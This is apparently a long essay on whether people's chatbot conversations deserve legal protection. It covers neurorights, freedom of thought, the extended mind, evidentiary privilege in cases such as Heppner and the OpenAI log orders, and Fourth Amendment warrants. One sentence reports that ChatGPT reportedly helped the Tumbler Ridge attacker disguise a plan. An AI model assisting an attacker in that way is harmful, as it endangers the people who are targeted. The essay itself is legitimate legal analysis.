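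The amendment's purpose points to a narrower scope. The senators' original proposal referred to information produced by brain activity that neurotechnology makes it possible to access. In the Senate debate of 21 April 2021, Girardi, the leading sponsor, said that Facebook and Google predict and modify behaviour using data that people generate, whereas neurotechnology could read the brain directly. He described the regulation of platforms as a later project, according to the Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile record. A chat log is data that a person generates, so by his account it belongs to that later project.

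The grammar also slightly favours the provider, because the sentence concerns the use of technology *on* people and the woman was using the chatbot herself. She could answer that the provider used its classifier on her.

A middle reading would cover what technology infers about someone's mental state, whatever data it uses. The provider's score for how dangerous she seemed would then count as brain information, but her message wouldn't. This fits the drafters' concern for neutrality better than the literal reading does, and it avoids protecting shopping lists. The result in her case is awkward, because it would restrict the automated scan, which she might not mind much, more clearly than it would restrict the stranger reading her words.

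A Chilean court would probably choose the narrow reading. Even if it didn't, she might lose, because Article 19 No. 1 also protects life, and the provider would argue that it read her message to protect her mother's life. She would probably do better to rely on Article 19's separate protections for privacy, personal data and private communications. On communications, the provider would argue that it intercepted nothing, because she had sent the message to its own service.

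### Protecting recordings or conclusions

Legislators in the United States have mostly adopted the narrow approach. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Connecticut and Montana followed in 2025. All four laws cover data produced by measuring the nervous system.

| State | What counts as neural data | Does a typed message count? |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system that a device can process | No |
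| California | Measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system, excluding anything inferred from non-neural information | No, by express exclusion |
| Connecticut | Measurements of the central nervous system only | No |
| Montana | Data from neurotechnology, excluding physical effects of neural activity such as movement | No, and typing is itself a movement |

Oddly, these definitions give special protection to an inference from a headband's electrical readings that a woman is anxious, but not to a message in which she types that she is terrified of her husband. The message might still be protected on other grounds.

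Other privacy rules may still protect the sentence. California, for example, also classes the contents of a person's messages as sensitive unless the business holding them was the intended recipient, which a chatbot provider can plausibly claim to be. Treating chats as neural data might not stop safety monitoring in California, because the state's privacy regulations let businesses use sensitive information when reasonably necessary to protect people's physical safety.

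Critics of these laws think legislators are protecting the wrong data. In a 2024 article in *Neuron*, Magee, Ienca and Farahany argued for protecting "cognitive biometric data", which includes brain recordings and other bodily signals, such as eye movements and heart rate, when someone can use them to infer mental states. This would still leave out most chat logs, since the meaning of a sentence isn't a bodily signal. In 2022, Ienca and the legal scholar Gianclaudio Malgieri had already proposed a broader category, "mental data", which they defined as any data that can be processed to infer a person's mental states. That certainly includes a conversation about wanting to die. The right Ienca proposed in 2017 covered only what a neurodevice records.

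*Neurorights*, a 2026 comparison of legal reforms in the global south, likewise includes inference among the things mental privacy should protect people against. The disagreement is about why brain data matters. A brain recording deserves more protection than a diary if the problem is that people can't control what a device picks up. But if the problem is how much someone else can learn, a frank chat log currently reveals far more than a consumer headband, which can at best estimate something like attention or stress.

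The EU's AI Act bans most systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, but only if they use biometric data. Under the European Commission's guidance, an employer could break the ban by inferring a worker's emotions from the way she types, but not by running her emails through software that detects anger.

Rules about inferring mental states would cover chat logs, but they would have to address safety monitoring explicitly. A classifier that looks for suicidal intent infers mental states, and people in danger often haven't consented to this. A ban on inference without consent would therefore end most such monitoring unless it made an exception for emergencies, and the debate would then be about the terms of that exception. Rules could also depend on how an inference is used, so that a provider could use it to display a helpline but not to sell advertising.

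In November 2025, UNESCO's member states tried to set a common standard by adopting a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, drafted by an expert group that Farahany co-chaired. It deals mainly with neurotechnology and neural data, but also addresses other data used to infer mental states. It doesn't bind governments as a treaty would. A chatbot isn't neurotechnology, so a user could cite the text only by analogy, as evidence that conclusions about the mind deserve care whatever their source.

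### The case against neurorights

Sceptics doubt that new rights were needed. Belisario and colleagues consider Chile's amendment redundant because the constitution already protected psychological integrity, privacy and personal data. Chilean data protection law also gave special treatment to sensitive information, including facts about someone's private life and beliefs. They argue that a machine that can read thoughts threatens the existing right to privacy without creating a new one, just as a new weapon doesn't change the right to life. *Consent in flux*, a 2026 article on brain–computer interfaces, reports a similar objection from the legal scholar Christoph Bublitz, who accepts many of the concerns but thinks existing rights can deal with many of them.

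Advocates can reply that old rights often need spelling out before courts apply them to new technology. Ienca and Andorno accept that existing privacy law could in principle cover brain data, but think rules designed for information people have already released don't suit such data. Their case is strongest for signals a person can't control, so it is weakest for chats, which people write deliberately.

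Another objection is that the brain isn't special. Belisario and colleagues argue that neurorights rest on an outdated separation of mind and body, and treat the brain as if it were the whole person, even though a brain on its own doesn't think or feel. This criticism weakens the case for neurorights but helps chatbot users, because if a brain recording has no special status, legislators have no reason to protect it more carefully than an equally revealing conversation.

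Sceptics also warn that having too many rights weakens each one, because courts may take none of them very seriously. Ienca and Andorno reply that cognitive liberty isn't just another right, because every other freedom depends on it. But nearly everything people do depends on the ability to think, so this reply could justify a great many new rights. The literal reading of Chile's amendment has the same weakness.

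Belisario and colleagues also suspect that neurorights in Chile have served politicians more than citizens. The Senate approved its version of the amendment by 39 votes to none, and the lower house approved the proposal in general by 143 to none, with one abstention. The critics take this consensus as a sign that nobody examined the proposal properly, and they describe Girardi's lawsuit as staged to promote the stalled bill. Their claim about the lawsuit has some truth in it, since Girardi had already spent years warning about brain data when he became a customer.

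But the debate was not as empty as they suggest. In December 2020, Senator Francisco Huenchumilla complained that the committee had not heard from specialists in constitutional law, and the attendance list for its later sessions includes a professor of the subject. Test cases also commonly start with a committed plaintiff. If Emotiv's terms were inadequate for Girardi, they were also inadequate for customers who had never read them.

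Whether existing rights are enough to protect a chatbot user depends largely on what courts accept as consent. Providers' policies tell users that staff may read their conversations, so a provider can argue that anyone who clicked "agree" consented. The appeals court took that view of Emotiv's terms, but the Supreme Court required specific consent, at least for research. A Chilean court could apply the stricter standard to human review of chats under ordinary privacy law, without deciding whether chats are brain data.

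## Is writing to a chatbot a form of thinking that the law should leave alone?

Writing to a chatbot can be a way of thinking, but that probably doesn't justify putting the log legally beyond anyone's reach. Human rights law protects thoughts far more strongly than words, so if a chat counts as thought, a government may never force access to it, even to prevent a murder.

### Where the law draws the line

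Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, and Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights both guarantee freedom of thought, conscience and religion. Both let states limit the freedom to *manifest* a religion or belief, for example to protect public safety or other people's rights, but neither provides for any limit on thought itself. According to the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 22* (1993), Article 18 "does not permit any limitations whatsoever" on freedom of thought and conscience. Lawyers call this inner realm the forum internum, and contrast it with the forum externum, where people speak and act.

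Suppose a woman with a six-week-old baby writes to a chatbot that she keeps picturing herself dropping him down the stairs. She is writing to find out what the thought means and has no plan to act on it. Unwanted thoughts like this are common among new mothers and are usually not a sign of danger, but a classifier might well flag her message.

If her message counts as thought, no court could order the provider to hand it over, and no legislature could require companies to scan for messages like it, no matter how many children that would save. If it counts as expression or private correspondence, the state could do both if the law allowed it and the intrusion was necessary and proportionate, and the baby's safety would be a reason to read the message.

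Both treaties bind states, so classifying chats as thought wouldn't automatically stop a company from scanning them voluntarily. It might still limit companies indirectly, because states sometimes have to protect people from intrusion by private parties. In 2017, for example, the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to protect an employee whose employer had monitored his private messages. But that case concerned privacy, and courts have hardly considered whether states have a similar duty to protect thought.

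The right to freedom of thought has received little legal attention. *The right to freedom of thought* (O'Callaghan, Cronin and colleagues, 2023) found no legal authority on what "thought" means. One reason it gives is that if thinking happens unseen inside the head, it's hard to know when anyone has violated the right. In 2021 the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, Ahmed Shaheed, proposed that the right has four parts. People should not have to reveal their thoughts, be punished for them or have others improperly alter them, and states should create conditions in which people can think freely. Shaheed's report mostly treats thought as internal. It raises the possibility that some thinking happens outside the head, but suggests that existing privacy law, which allows exceptions, may protect this well enough.

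### The argument for protecting chats

Several philosophers and psychologists think that the law has put the boundary in the wrong place. Put together, their work supports this argument:

1. Part of a person's mind can be outside their head. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to remember in a notebook that he always carries. He wants to see an exhibition, looks up the museum's address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is healthy, recalls the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto did as well, since the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

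2. If a notebook can be part of a mind, so can a phone or laptop, and its contents deserve the protection we would give to the contents of a brain. The philosopher Orestis Palermos calls these contents "mental data". In Cardiff University's *Mind my extended mind* (2023), he suggests that the law might forbid all access to them, or that companies might have to design devices so that nobody else could get at them, whatever the law demanded.

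3. People also think by talking. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued that a child first thinks aloud with an adult and only later does so silently. Simon McCarthy-Jones, a psychologist at Trinity College Dublin, calls thinking aloud with others "thoughtspeech". In *Your mind needs you!* (McCarthy-Jones, 2025), he cites evidence that groups can solve a reasoning puzzle better than individuals, and suggests that some conversations with ChatGPT are arguably a form of thinking.

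4. Since the law protects thought absolutely, it should do so wherever the thinking happens, including in a chat. McCarthy-Jones draws this conclusion in a 2026 essay, *The state can read your mind*.

McCarthy-Jones's essay would protect only text that is "genuinely exploratory and unfinished". In a chapter of a Cambridge handbook, *What is thought and what makes it free* (2025), he and the philosopher Joel Walmsley propose narrower tests. They would give diaries and internet searches absolute protection only when people use them to govern their own lives, and conversations only when people are seeking the truth. He also told Park, in an interview for the *Freethinker* magazine, that the limits of protection could follow existing law on defamation and on real threats of physical harm. Within those limits his proposal is radical, because no court could use a diary as evidence against its author.

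The essay opens with a weak example. In 2025, *New Scientist* used a freedom of information request to obtain the UK technology secretary's ChatGPT conversations about his official work. The public has a much better claim to see how a minister uses a chatbot in his job than the police have to see what a new mother types to one at night.

McCarthy-Jones distinguishes two possible reasons for giving thought absolute protection. Thoughts in the head may be harmless to others, or thinking may be so important that we should leave it alone even when it does harm. Only the second reason could justify absolute protection for chats, because a chat can be dangerous in a way that a silent thought isn't. For example, a chatbot might answer questions about doses of poison.

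### Is a chatbot like Otto's notebook?

Clark and Chalmers don't count every useful object as part of a mind. They list four features of Otto's case. He rarely acts without consulting his notebook when it's relevant, he can easily get the information in it, he automatically trusts that information, and he consciously accepted it in the past, which is why it's there. In 1998 they thought the internet would probably fail on several of these counts, except for someone who relied on computers and trusted them to an unusual degree.

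Such people are no longer unusual. Someone who always carries a chatbot and consults it before every decision can rely on having it almost as much as Otto can rely on having his notebook. Clark and Chalmers wouldn't worry about an occasional interruption, since Inga also loses access to her memory when she is asleep or drunk. But a provider may end the chat or suspend the account because of what the person wrote, perhaps when they rely on the chatbot most. Most users also act without consulting it most of the time. The new mother, for example, picks up her baby without checking her log.

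Trust varies even more, from people who accept whatever a chatbot tells them to people who check everything. If automatic trust were required for protection, the law would protect the most credulous users most, which would be strange. The Brains Blog's *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment* casts doubt on this condition with an imaginary man called Dotto, who never trusts the names that come to mind when he sees a face, although they are always right. His memory still seems to be part of his mind, so being sceptical of a chatbot need not disqualify a user.

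Past acceptance is the condition that writing to a chatbot meets least well, though Clark and Chalmers doubted that it was essential. Otto wrote down the address because he believed it, but the new mother doesn't believe that she will drop her baby, and she may delete the sentence a minute later. So the unfinished writing that McCarthy-Jones most wants to protect is the least like Otto's notes.

Another of Clark and Chalmers's examples fits better. A Scrabble player shuffles the tiles on the rack to see what words they suggest, and Clark and Chalmers count the shuffling as part of the player's thought. Writing to a chatbot can work the same way. Palermos also relies on mental processes when it is doubtful that something counts as a belief. *Review of Cyborg Rights* (Capriati, 2026), a review of his 2025 book, reports his argument that even if Otto's notes aren't beliefs, Otto's way of remembering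 still extends into the notebook.

But the process of thinking ends, and a photograph of the Scrabble rack taken after the game only records it. The same seems true of a chat log that a reviewer reads the next day. An advocate could answer that Inga's stored memories are records too, but a stored record becomes part of a mind through the kind of reliance that Otto has on his notebook, and most chatbot users don't rely on their logs that way. The argument therefore protects a conversation best while it is going on, which would make live automated scanning a more serious intrusion than later human review, although many users would feel the opposite.

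A chatbot answers, unlike a notebook, and this helps the argument at first because Palermos's test for whether a device is part of someone's mind is ongoing two-way interaction between them. Clark and Chalmers even allow that one partner in a highly interdependent couple could hold some of the other's beliefs. But Carter (2020), in *Varieties of (Extended) Thought Manipulation*, points out that handing our thinking over to technology gives others new ways to manipulate it. If a chatbot's replies were part of the new mother's mind, the company would alter her thoughts every time it retrained the model, and an absolute right might forbid this. It's more plausible that her messages are her thinking and the replies are something she thinks about, like a friend's advice.

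Thoughtspeech avoids this problem because two people can think together without becoming one mind. It's less clear that a chatbot can be a partner in seeking the truth. If the published logs are accurate, ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge attacker disguise a plan.

None of the four conditions concerns who owns the tool, so Otto's notebook would still be part of his memory if he rented it. The difference that matters for privacy is that the provider keeps the chat log and can read it without the user noticing, whereas someone would have to take Otto's notebook to read it. The extended mind thesis is about what belongs to a mind, so it doesn't settle who may read the log.

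### Objections

The most obvious objection is that the treaties protect thought before a person expresses it, and the woman chose to send her words to another party. McCarthy-Jones answers that expression can itself be thinking, since people often discover what they think by writing it down. That seems right, and sending text to a company's computer can't be enough to turn thought into speech, because someone who keeps a diary in an online document does the same. But this is a better reason to respect her privacy than to make it absolute. The core case for the forum internum is a person whom the state forces to confess a belief, and she is not in that position.

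She also accepted the provider's terms. People can share their thoughts with anyone they like, so an absolute right against the state doesn't stop her from letting a company read them. But accepting the terms may not amount to that permission, because few people read the policies, and only one of the five services that Christakis compared warned users about human reviewers in the interface. A clear notice that software scans for danger would largely answer this objection, but it wouldn't show that she had agreed to let the police read her messages.

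McCarthy-Jones can exclude typed threats from protection without giving up his theory, because to threaten somebody is to do something to them. Asking how much of a poison would kill a child is also a step towards killing one. The case of the Florida woman whom Anthropic reported for threatening the sheriff's office is harder to classify, because her words reached the sheriff only through the company's staff.

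The exclusion causes a deeper problem, because somebody or something has to examine a message to know whether it is a threat or an attempt to understand a frightening thought. The tests of self-government and truth-seeking have the same flaw, since both depend on what the writer was doing. A court could apply them after a dispute arises, but a provider would have to scan every conversation to find out which ones are protected from scanning. Absolute protection that depends on content is therefore likely to work in practice like qualified protection with a strong presumption against reading.

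A different difficulty for Palermos's version is that if phones, laptops and notebooks are parts of minds, it is unclear what the police may still search. Critics of the extended mind call this "cognitive bloat". The two-way interaction test excludes the desk and the lamp, but not most of the devices that investigators care about. The Conversation's *Is access to our phones a step toward the police wanting access* notes that we already tolerate searches of homes, diaries and computers. A critical commentary on Palermos, *Equivocation and Impracticality in Spyridon Palermos’ “Data, Metadata, Mental Data?”* (2023), suggests that if governments could read minds, many people would let them look there for evidence of child abuse. Palermos accepts that preventing a terrorist attack might justify access.

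Capriati objects to the whole comparison. He thinks people find mind-reading far more disturbing than a search of their phone because thoughts never fit perfectly into language, whereas anything on a phone is already in words, pictures or sound. This intuition is widespread, but it may partly reflect habit, since we are used to phone searches and nobody has yet had their mind read. The intuition also fits a phone's photographs and maps better than a conversation in which someone was struggling to find the words.

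Defenders of mental data can accept protection that is less than absolute. White and Skorburg (2023), in *Why Canada’s Artificial Intelligence and Data Act Needs “Mental Data”*, wanted a Canadian bill to treat AI systems that use such data as high-impact, which would have brought extra regulatory duties. They answer the objection that the concept is too contested for law by pointing to animal welfare. Philosophers still disagree about what sentience is, yet the UK extended legal protection to octopuses and crabs after a review of the evidence found that they are probably sentient. This is a good argument for a rule that adds safeguards, but it wouldn't justify an absolute rule, under which drawing the boundary wrongly would do much more harm.

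### What a log reveals that the writer never wrote

Software can also draw conclusions from the words a user writes. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much a model can work out from one conversation. They simulated the users because using real patients would have created the risk they were studying.

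One study used 240 profiles from a national US health survey, 80 each from people with low, moderate and serious distress. Claude played each person, with instructions to be casual, keep personal details private by default and deflect sensitive questions. GPT-5.4 played the chatbot without seeing the profile. The simulated users wrote about 12 messages on average. The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 each transcript and asked it to infer 21 facts about the person, such as age, occupation, medication and severity of depression, with up to three guesses for each.

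| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Facts correctly inferred per profile, first guess only | 33%, or about 7 of 21 |
| Facts correctly inferred per profile, any of three guesses | 41%, or about 8.5 of 21 |
| Accuracy when the model ventured an answer, first guess only | 76.5% |
| Accuracy when the model ventured an answer, any of three guesses | 94.3% |
| Conversations that exposed at least one of six sensitive mental health facts | 239 of 240 |
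| Conversations that exposed all six | 108 of 240 |

In the worst case the model got 15 facts right. It described a 43-year-old married mother with a master's degree who worked in a hospital, had anxiety and depression, and had been in counselling during the past year but no longer was. Her employer would need little more than that to recognise her. People in serious distress were no more exposed than people in mild distress, and longer conversations revealed only slightly more.

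The rates for mental health are probably too high. Wang and colleagues found about nine facts per conversation in both their transcripts and real counselling sessions. But the simulated users revealed how depressed they were in 86% of conversations, compared with 27% of the real sessions, while real clients revealed more about their age and sex. The three-guess figures also overstate the model's accuracy, because one of the six sensitive facts, a distress score, had only three possible values. And any conversation about mental health will reveal something about the speaker's mental health.

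A more important limit for the question of thought is that the study doesn't show how much of the 33% to 41% was inference, because it counts a fact as exposed whether the simulated user stated it outright or the model worked it out from hints. Wang and colleagues note that people tended to state their age or marital status plainly and to express their mental health indirectly. The model's first guess about mental health was still right about 75% of the time. This supports the more modest conclusion that software can often identify a state of mind from remarks that only hint at it.

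If a program infers from a new mother's messages that she is depressed, the argument about thought changes, because the inference isn't part of her extended mind. She never wrote it or accepted it. Rainey argues in *Neurorights versus Externalism about Mental Content* that so-called mind reading from brain scans is really the prediction of mental states. That description also fits a classifier that infers depression from messages.

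Yet inference is in one respect closer to what protecting the forum internum was meant to prevent. People decide what to put into words, but a program can detect depression they never decided to reveal. In his 2021 report, Shaheed raised a similar worry about neuroscience, that states might punish people for thoughts they had only inferred. So there's a good case for an absolute rule that no one should be punished solely because software has inferred what they think. Police could still arrest someone for making a threat, because they would be acting on what the person had done.

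Wang and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could end a conversation with a summary of what the conversation might reveal about the user, separating what the user stated from what software could infer. They haven't tested whether this helps, and a new mother might not want to read a list of her probable diagnoses in the middle of the night. But the summary would make a user's consent more meaningful than clicking to accept the terms of service.

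### Intellectual privacy

The law could protect exploratory writing without deciding where the mind ends. Since 2008, the American law professor Neil Richards has argued for intellectual privacy, which is protection from surveillance and interference while people form their ideas, whether by thinking, reading or talking to someone they trust, and before they are ready to share those ideas more widely. He reasons that people who know someone is watching tend to retreat to safe, conventional ideas, and that a society that values free speech needs people who have had the chance to develop something worth saying.

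O'Callaghan and colleagues describe privacy as giving people the intellectual "breathing space" that free thought requires. On this view, the new mother needed privacy because she was working something out and would probably have stopped if a stranger had been reading. That holds whether her message was part of her mind, an expression of it or a question to a machine.

Courts have applied this kind of reasoning to books. In 2002 the Supreme Court of Colorado stopped the police from finding out who had bought two books on making illegal drugs from a Denver bookshop. The police had a specific reason to ask, because they had found the books in a home with a drug laboratory. The court still required them to show a compelling need for that particular record, and held that the shop was entitled to contest the search before it took place.

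A similar rule for chat logs would let the police obtain a particular conversation when they had a strong reason to want it, but not search everyone's conversations for suspicious remarks. It would apply less clearly to the arrests in Brazil and Florida, because the provider found those messages before the police received them. Richards has also argued that companies holding records of people's reading and searching should keep them confidential. If chatbot providers had such a duty, they would have to justify referrals to the police as exceptions to it. How serious a danger should be to justify a referral depends on how privacy weighs against harm.

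Intellectual privacy is weaker than an absolute right, and Richards's argument for it relies on the claim that surveillance makes people hold back. The evidence for this claim is mixed. If monitoring barely affected what people wrote, the argument would lose much of its force. The extended mind argument would not, since reading someone's thoughts would be wrong even if they carried on thinking them.

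## Can evidentiary privilege protect what people tell a chatbot?

Evidentiary privilege currently gives almost no protection to people who confide in a chatbot, and even a new privilege would not restrict most safety monitoring. A privilege limits what a court can hear, but a provider can scan chats, have staff read them and report users to the police without involving a court.

*ChatGPT como testigo* (Racovsky, 2026) reports that the Washington Post counted at least 12 US court cases in two years that involved chatbot histories. It also reports experts' warnings that the logs reveal people's thoughts and intentions with unusual clarity. That clarity makes the logs useful to prosecutors, and it is also why their writers want them kept private.

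### What a privilege does

Courts can normally order people to testify and hand over documents. A privilege lets someone refuse to reveal a particular kind of communication, such as what they told their lawyer, even if it is true and would decide the case. Courts recognise few privileges because each one can keep relevant evidence out of court.

The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore, whose treatise on evidence first appeared in 1904, proposed four conditions for a privilege:

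1. The people communicating were confident that nobody would disclose what they said.
2. Their relationship can't work properly without confidentiality.
3. The community thinks the relationship is worth fostering.
4. Disclosure would harm the relationship more than it would help the court reach the right result.

Canadian courts still use these conditions to decide individual claims. US federal courts have more freedom, since under their rules of evidence they develop privileges in the light of "reason and experience". The Supreme Court recognized a privilege for therapy this way in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996).

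Mary Lu Redmond, a police officer in Illinois, was on duty in 1991 when she shot and killed a man. She then had about 50 counselling sessions with a clinical social worker. The man's estate sued her and asked for the social worker's notes. Redmond and the social worker refused, and the trial judge told the jury it could assume the notes were unfavourable to her. The jury awarded the estate $545,000. The Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to two that the notes were privileged.

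The Court reasoned that therapy works only if patients speak frankly, and that the mere possibility of disclosure may stop them from doing so. The public benefits when people get effective treatment. Refusing a privilege would also give courts little evidence, since patients who feared disclosure would not have made the damaging statements. All fifty states already had some form of the privilege.

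A lower court had wanted judges to weigh the patient's privacy against the need for evidence in each case. The Supreme Court rejected this approach because a patient has to know in advance whether a conversation is protected. It left room for an exception when someone is in serious danger.

Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, asked why the law should protect talks with a therapist but not with a mother, who probably does more for most people's mental health. He also pointed out that therapy had thrived before federal courts protected it. His objection applies with some force to chatbots, because people also confide in them without a professional relationship.

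### A late-night chat under Wigmore's conditions

Suppose a nurse writes to a chatbot a week after a patient died on her shift. She says she was exhausted, may have misread the chart and can't stop thinking she killed him. The patient's family later sues her, and their lawyer asks for her chats. If she had told a therapist instead, she could normally keep what she said out of court.

She can fairly argue that her message was confidential. She probably assumed that nobody would read it, and few of the services that Christakis compared would have told her otherwise on screen. The law professors Roth and Wexler (2026) note in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* that the usual test is whether someone took reasonable steps to keep a communication confidential, and that the law doesn't require clients to investigate the technical fine print of an online service. But this argument gets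 weaker as more people learn from the news that providers read chats.

Her claim is much weaker on whether the relationship needs confidentiality. She wrote without any privilege, as do millions of others, including many who doubt that their chats are private. Fear of consequences does silence some people, but the therapy clients who hid suicidal thoughts mostly feared being hospitalised, not sued. The *Jaffee* Court had no measurements of candour either, but it could rely on the agreement of the mental health professions and fifty state legislatures. Chatbot users have no comparable support.

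People disagree about whether the community wants to foster the relationship. Some states have legislated against it, including Illinois, which in 2025 barred companies from offering AI therapy. Bereaved families are suing providers over suicides. But some people who can't afford a therapist say the chatbot helps them.

Weighing the harms of a privilege depends on how candid people would be without one. In *Jaffee* the Court thought a privilege would sacrifice little evidence, because without one the evidence would not exist. The nurse's message exists without a privilege, so creating one would deprive the family of evidence. The more freely people already confide, the more evidence a new privilege would hide, and the weaker the case for it.

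A privilege would keep less evidence from the family than it might seem, though, because it covers what someone said to a confidant, not the underlying facts. The family's lawyer could still ask the nurse under oath whether she misread the chart. Her message may also be poor evidence, because people often blame themselves for deaths they didn't cause. A Canadian judge applying the conditions to her case alone might protect the message, but she couldn't have known that when she wrote it.

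### How courts have ruled

In the leading US case, the user lost his claim of privilege. A grand jury indicted Bradley Heppner, a finance executive, in October 2025 for allegedly defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was a target, he had used Claude to write reports on how he might defend himself. When FBI agents arrested him, they searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. Some of what he typed came from his lawyers, and he later gave them the results, but they hadn't told him to use Claude.

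Judge Jed Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, held that neither of two protections applied. The attorney–client privilege failed for three reasons:

- Claude is not a lawyer, and recognised privileges require "a trusting human relationship".
- The chats were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on them and disclose them to third parties, including government regulators.
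- Heppner did not write to Claude in order to obtain legal advice. Because he was acting on his own initiative, what mattered was whether he wanted advice from Claude itself, which disclaims giving any. Rakoff thought this point closer, and said that Claude might arguably have counted as the lawyers' agent if they had directed him to use it.

The other protection, the work-product doctrine, protects material that people prepare for litigation. Rakoff held that it protects lawyers' thinking, so it didn't cover reports that Heppner prepared on his own initiative.

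The finding on confidentiality should worry the nurse most. If it is right, it would defeat almost any privilege claim involving a provider with similar terms, including a claim modelled on therapy. Lawfare criticises Rakoff for treating the privacy policy as decisive, because lawyers can store privileged documents with a cloud company without losing the privilege if the company takes reasonable steps to keep them confidential. That comparison fits the storage of chats, but it fits less well when a provider has staff read some of them and may send them to the police.

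Other courts have been more protective of people who use AI to prepare a case. The day Rakoff announced his decision, a federal court in Michigan refused a demand for everything about a litigant's use of AI tools in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. It compared such use to traditional preparation for a lawsuit and rejected the argument that using ChatGPT gave up work-product protection, according to Morgan Lewis' *When AI Meets Privilege* (2026). Nelson Mullins' *Everything's Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats* (2026) counts four rulings in roughly four months, whose outcomes varied with the doctrine, the tool and how the litigant had used it.

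| Case (2026) | Who wrote the chats | What the opponent wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Heppner*, February | An executive facing criminal charges | Chats that agents had seized from his home | Not protected |
| *Warner*, February | A litigant without a lawyer | Everything about the use of AI tools | Protected as work product |
| *Morgan v. V2X*, March | A litigant without a lawyer | The name of the AI program | Court treated AI exchanges as work product, arguably in passing |
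| *Tate Group*, June | A company's side in a business dispute | ChatGPT conversations the company had withheld | Sharing information with ChatGPT did not necessarily give up protection |
| *Recchio*, June | A litigant without a lawyer | Prompts, uploads and outputs, directly from OpenAI | Judge blocked the demand |

In the Texas case, the judge read the ChatGPT conversations privately before ruling and expressly disagreed with the contrary federal decision, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026). In *Recchio*, a lender subpoenaed OpenAI. The defendant called the subpoena a "fishing expedition" through his private workspace, and the judge agreed that work-product protection applied, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records*.

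None of these rulings would help the nurse much, because they protect people who are preparing for litigation. She was writing about guilt a week after a death, and would have had more protection if she had asked the chatbot how to defend herself.

A privilege also wouldn't necessarily stop the police from getting her chats. Prosecutors obtained a warrant for the ChatGPT conversations of Richard Kim, a former casino-company executive charged with fraud. His lawyers argued that the results would reveal privileged communications, and the judge told OpenAI not to respond until she had decided, as Lee (2026) reported in *Former Goldman Sachs Casino Fraudster Moves to Quash OpenAI Subpoena Citing Privilege*. A week later she rejected the challenge. Roth and Wexler explain that a privilege doesn't make material immune from a valid warrant, though it can limit which of the seized documents investigators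 may read.

### Twenty million conversations

A person can also lose control of a chat in a lawsuit that has nothing to do with them. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and want ChatGPT's logs to see how it used their articles. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep output it would otherwise have deleted (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025), so for several months, deleting a conversation did not reliably destroy it.

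Wang later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had chosen them at random from conversations between December 2022 and November 2024, excluding business, education and developer accounts, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). The order therefore covered the conversations of ordinary consumers, who are the most likely to have written about their marriages.

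OpenAI offered to search the sample for conversations involving the publishers' work and hand over only those. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* quotes a filing in which OpenAI objected that its users had no stake in the case and no chance to defend their information, while the publishers were protecting their own employees' chats. This is a good objection, though the publishers also had a reason not to let their opponent choose the evidence.

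Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026, rejecting the privacy argument, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. The sample was a small part of the tens of billions of logs that OpenAI holds, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). Stein also relied on the removal of identifying details and on a protective order restricting who could see the chats. He distinguished the chats from wiretapped phone calls because users had voluntarily submitted their words to OpenAI. Six weeks later, Rakoff cited this reasoning in rejecting a claim to confidentiality by Heppner, a named defendant, although Stein's ruling concerned anonymous logs in a copyright case.

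Removing names only partly protects intimate conversations. In simulations by Wang, Keedy and colleagues, a model could work out a person's age, job and psychiatric history from one chat. In March 2026 the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The order also gave the plaintiffs parts of the OpenAI president's journal, which illustrates that diaries have no privilege either.

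### Do the police need a warrant?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires the police to get a warrant before a search, but only where someone has a reasonable expectation of privacy. Under the third-party doctrine, people usually lose that expectation for information they voluntarily give to a company. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in 1976 to bank records and in 1979 to the phone numbers a person dials. A broad reading of the doctrine would let the police obtain any chat log without a warrant.

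The EFF argues that the Constitution already protects chats because it protects the contents of letters and emails. Two decisions support this. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the police need a warrant for emails stored with a provider, since the provider resembles a post office. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week or more of a phone's location records, partly because they reveal so much about a person's life, and a year of chats may well reveal more.

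The government could answer that an email provider only carries a message to somebody else, whereas a chatbot company is the recipient. If you write to a friend, the friend may show your letter to the police. In *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court also stressed that phones record location without their owners doing anything, while a chat exists only because someone typed it. The EFF probably has the better argument, because few users think they are writing to the company's staff.

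Safety monitoring makes the argument harder. The *Warshak* court said that a provider's stated intention to "audit, inspect, and monitor" emails might defeat a user's expectation of privacy, and chatbot providers state such an intention. Human review can matter too. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled in *United States v. Wilson* that the police needed a warrant to open images that Google's software had reported but no Google employee had viewed. Other appeals courts disagree with that ruling, but under the reasoning in *Wilson* the police may look without a warrant at whatever a company's reviewer has already read.

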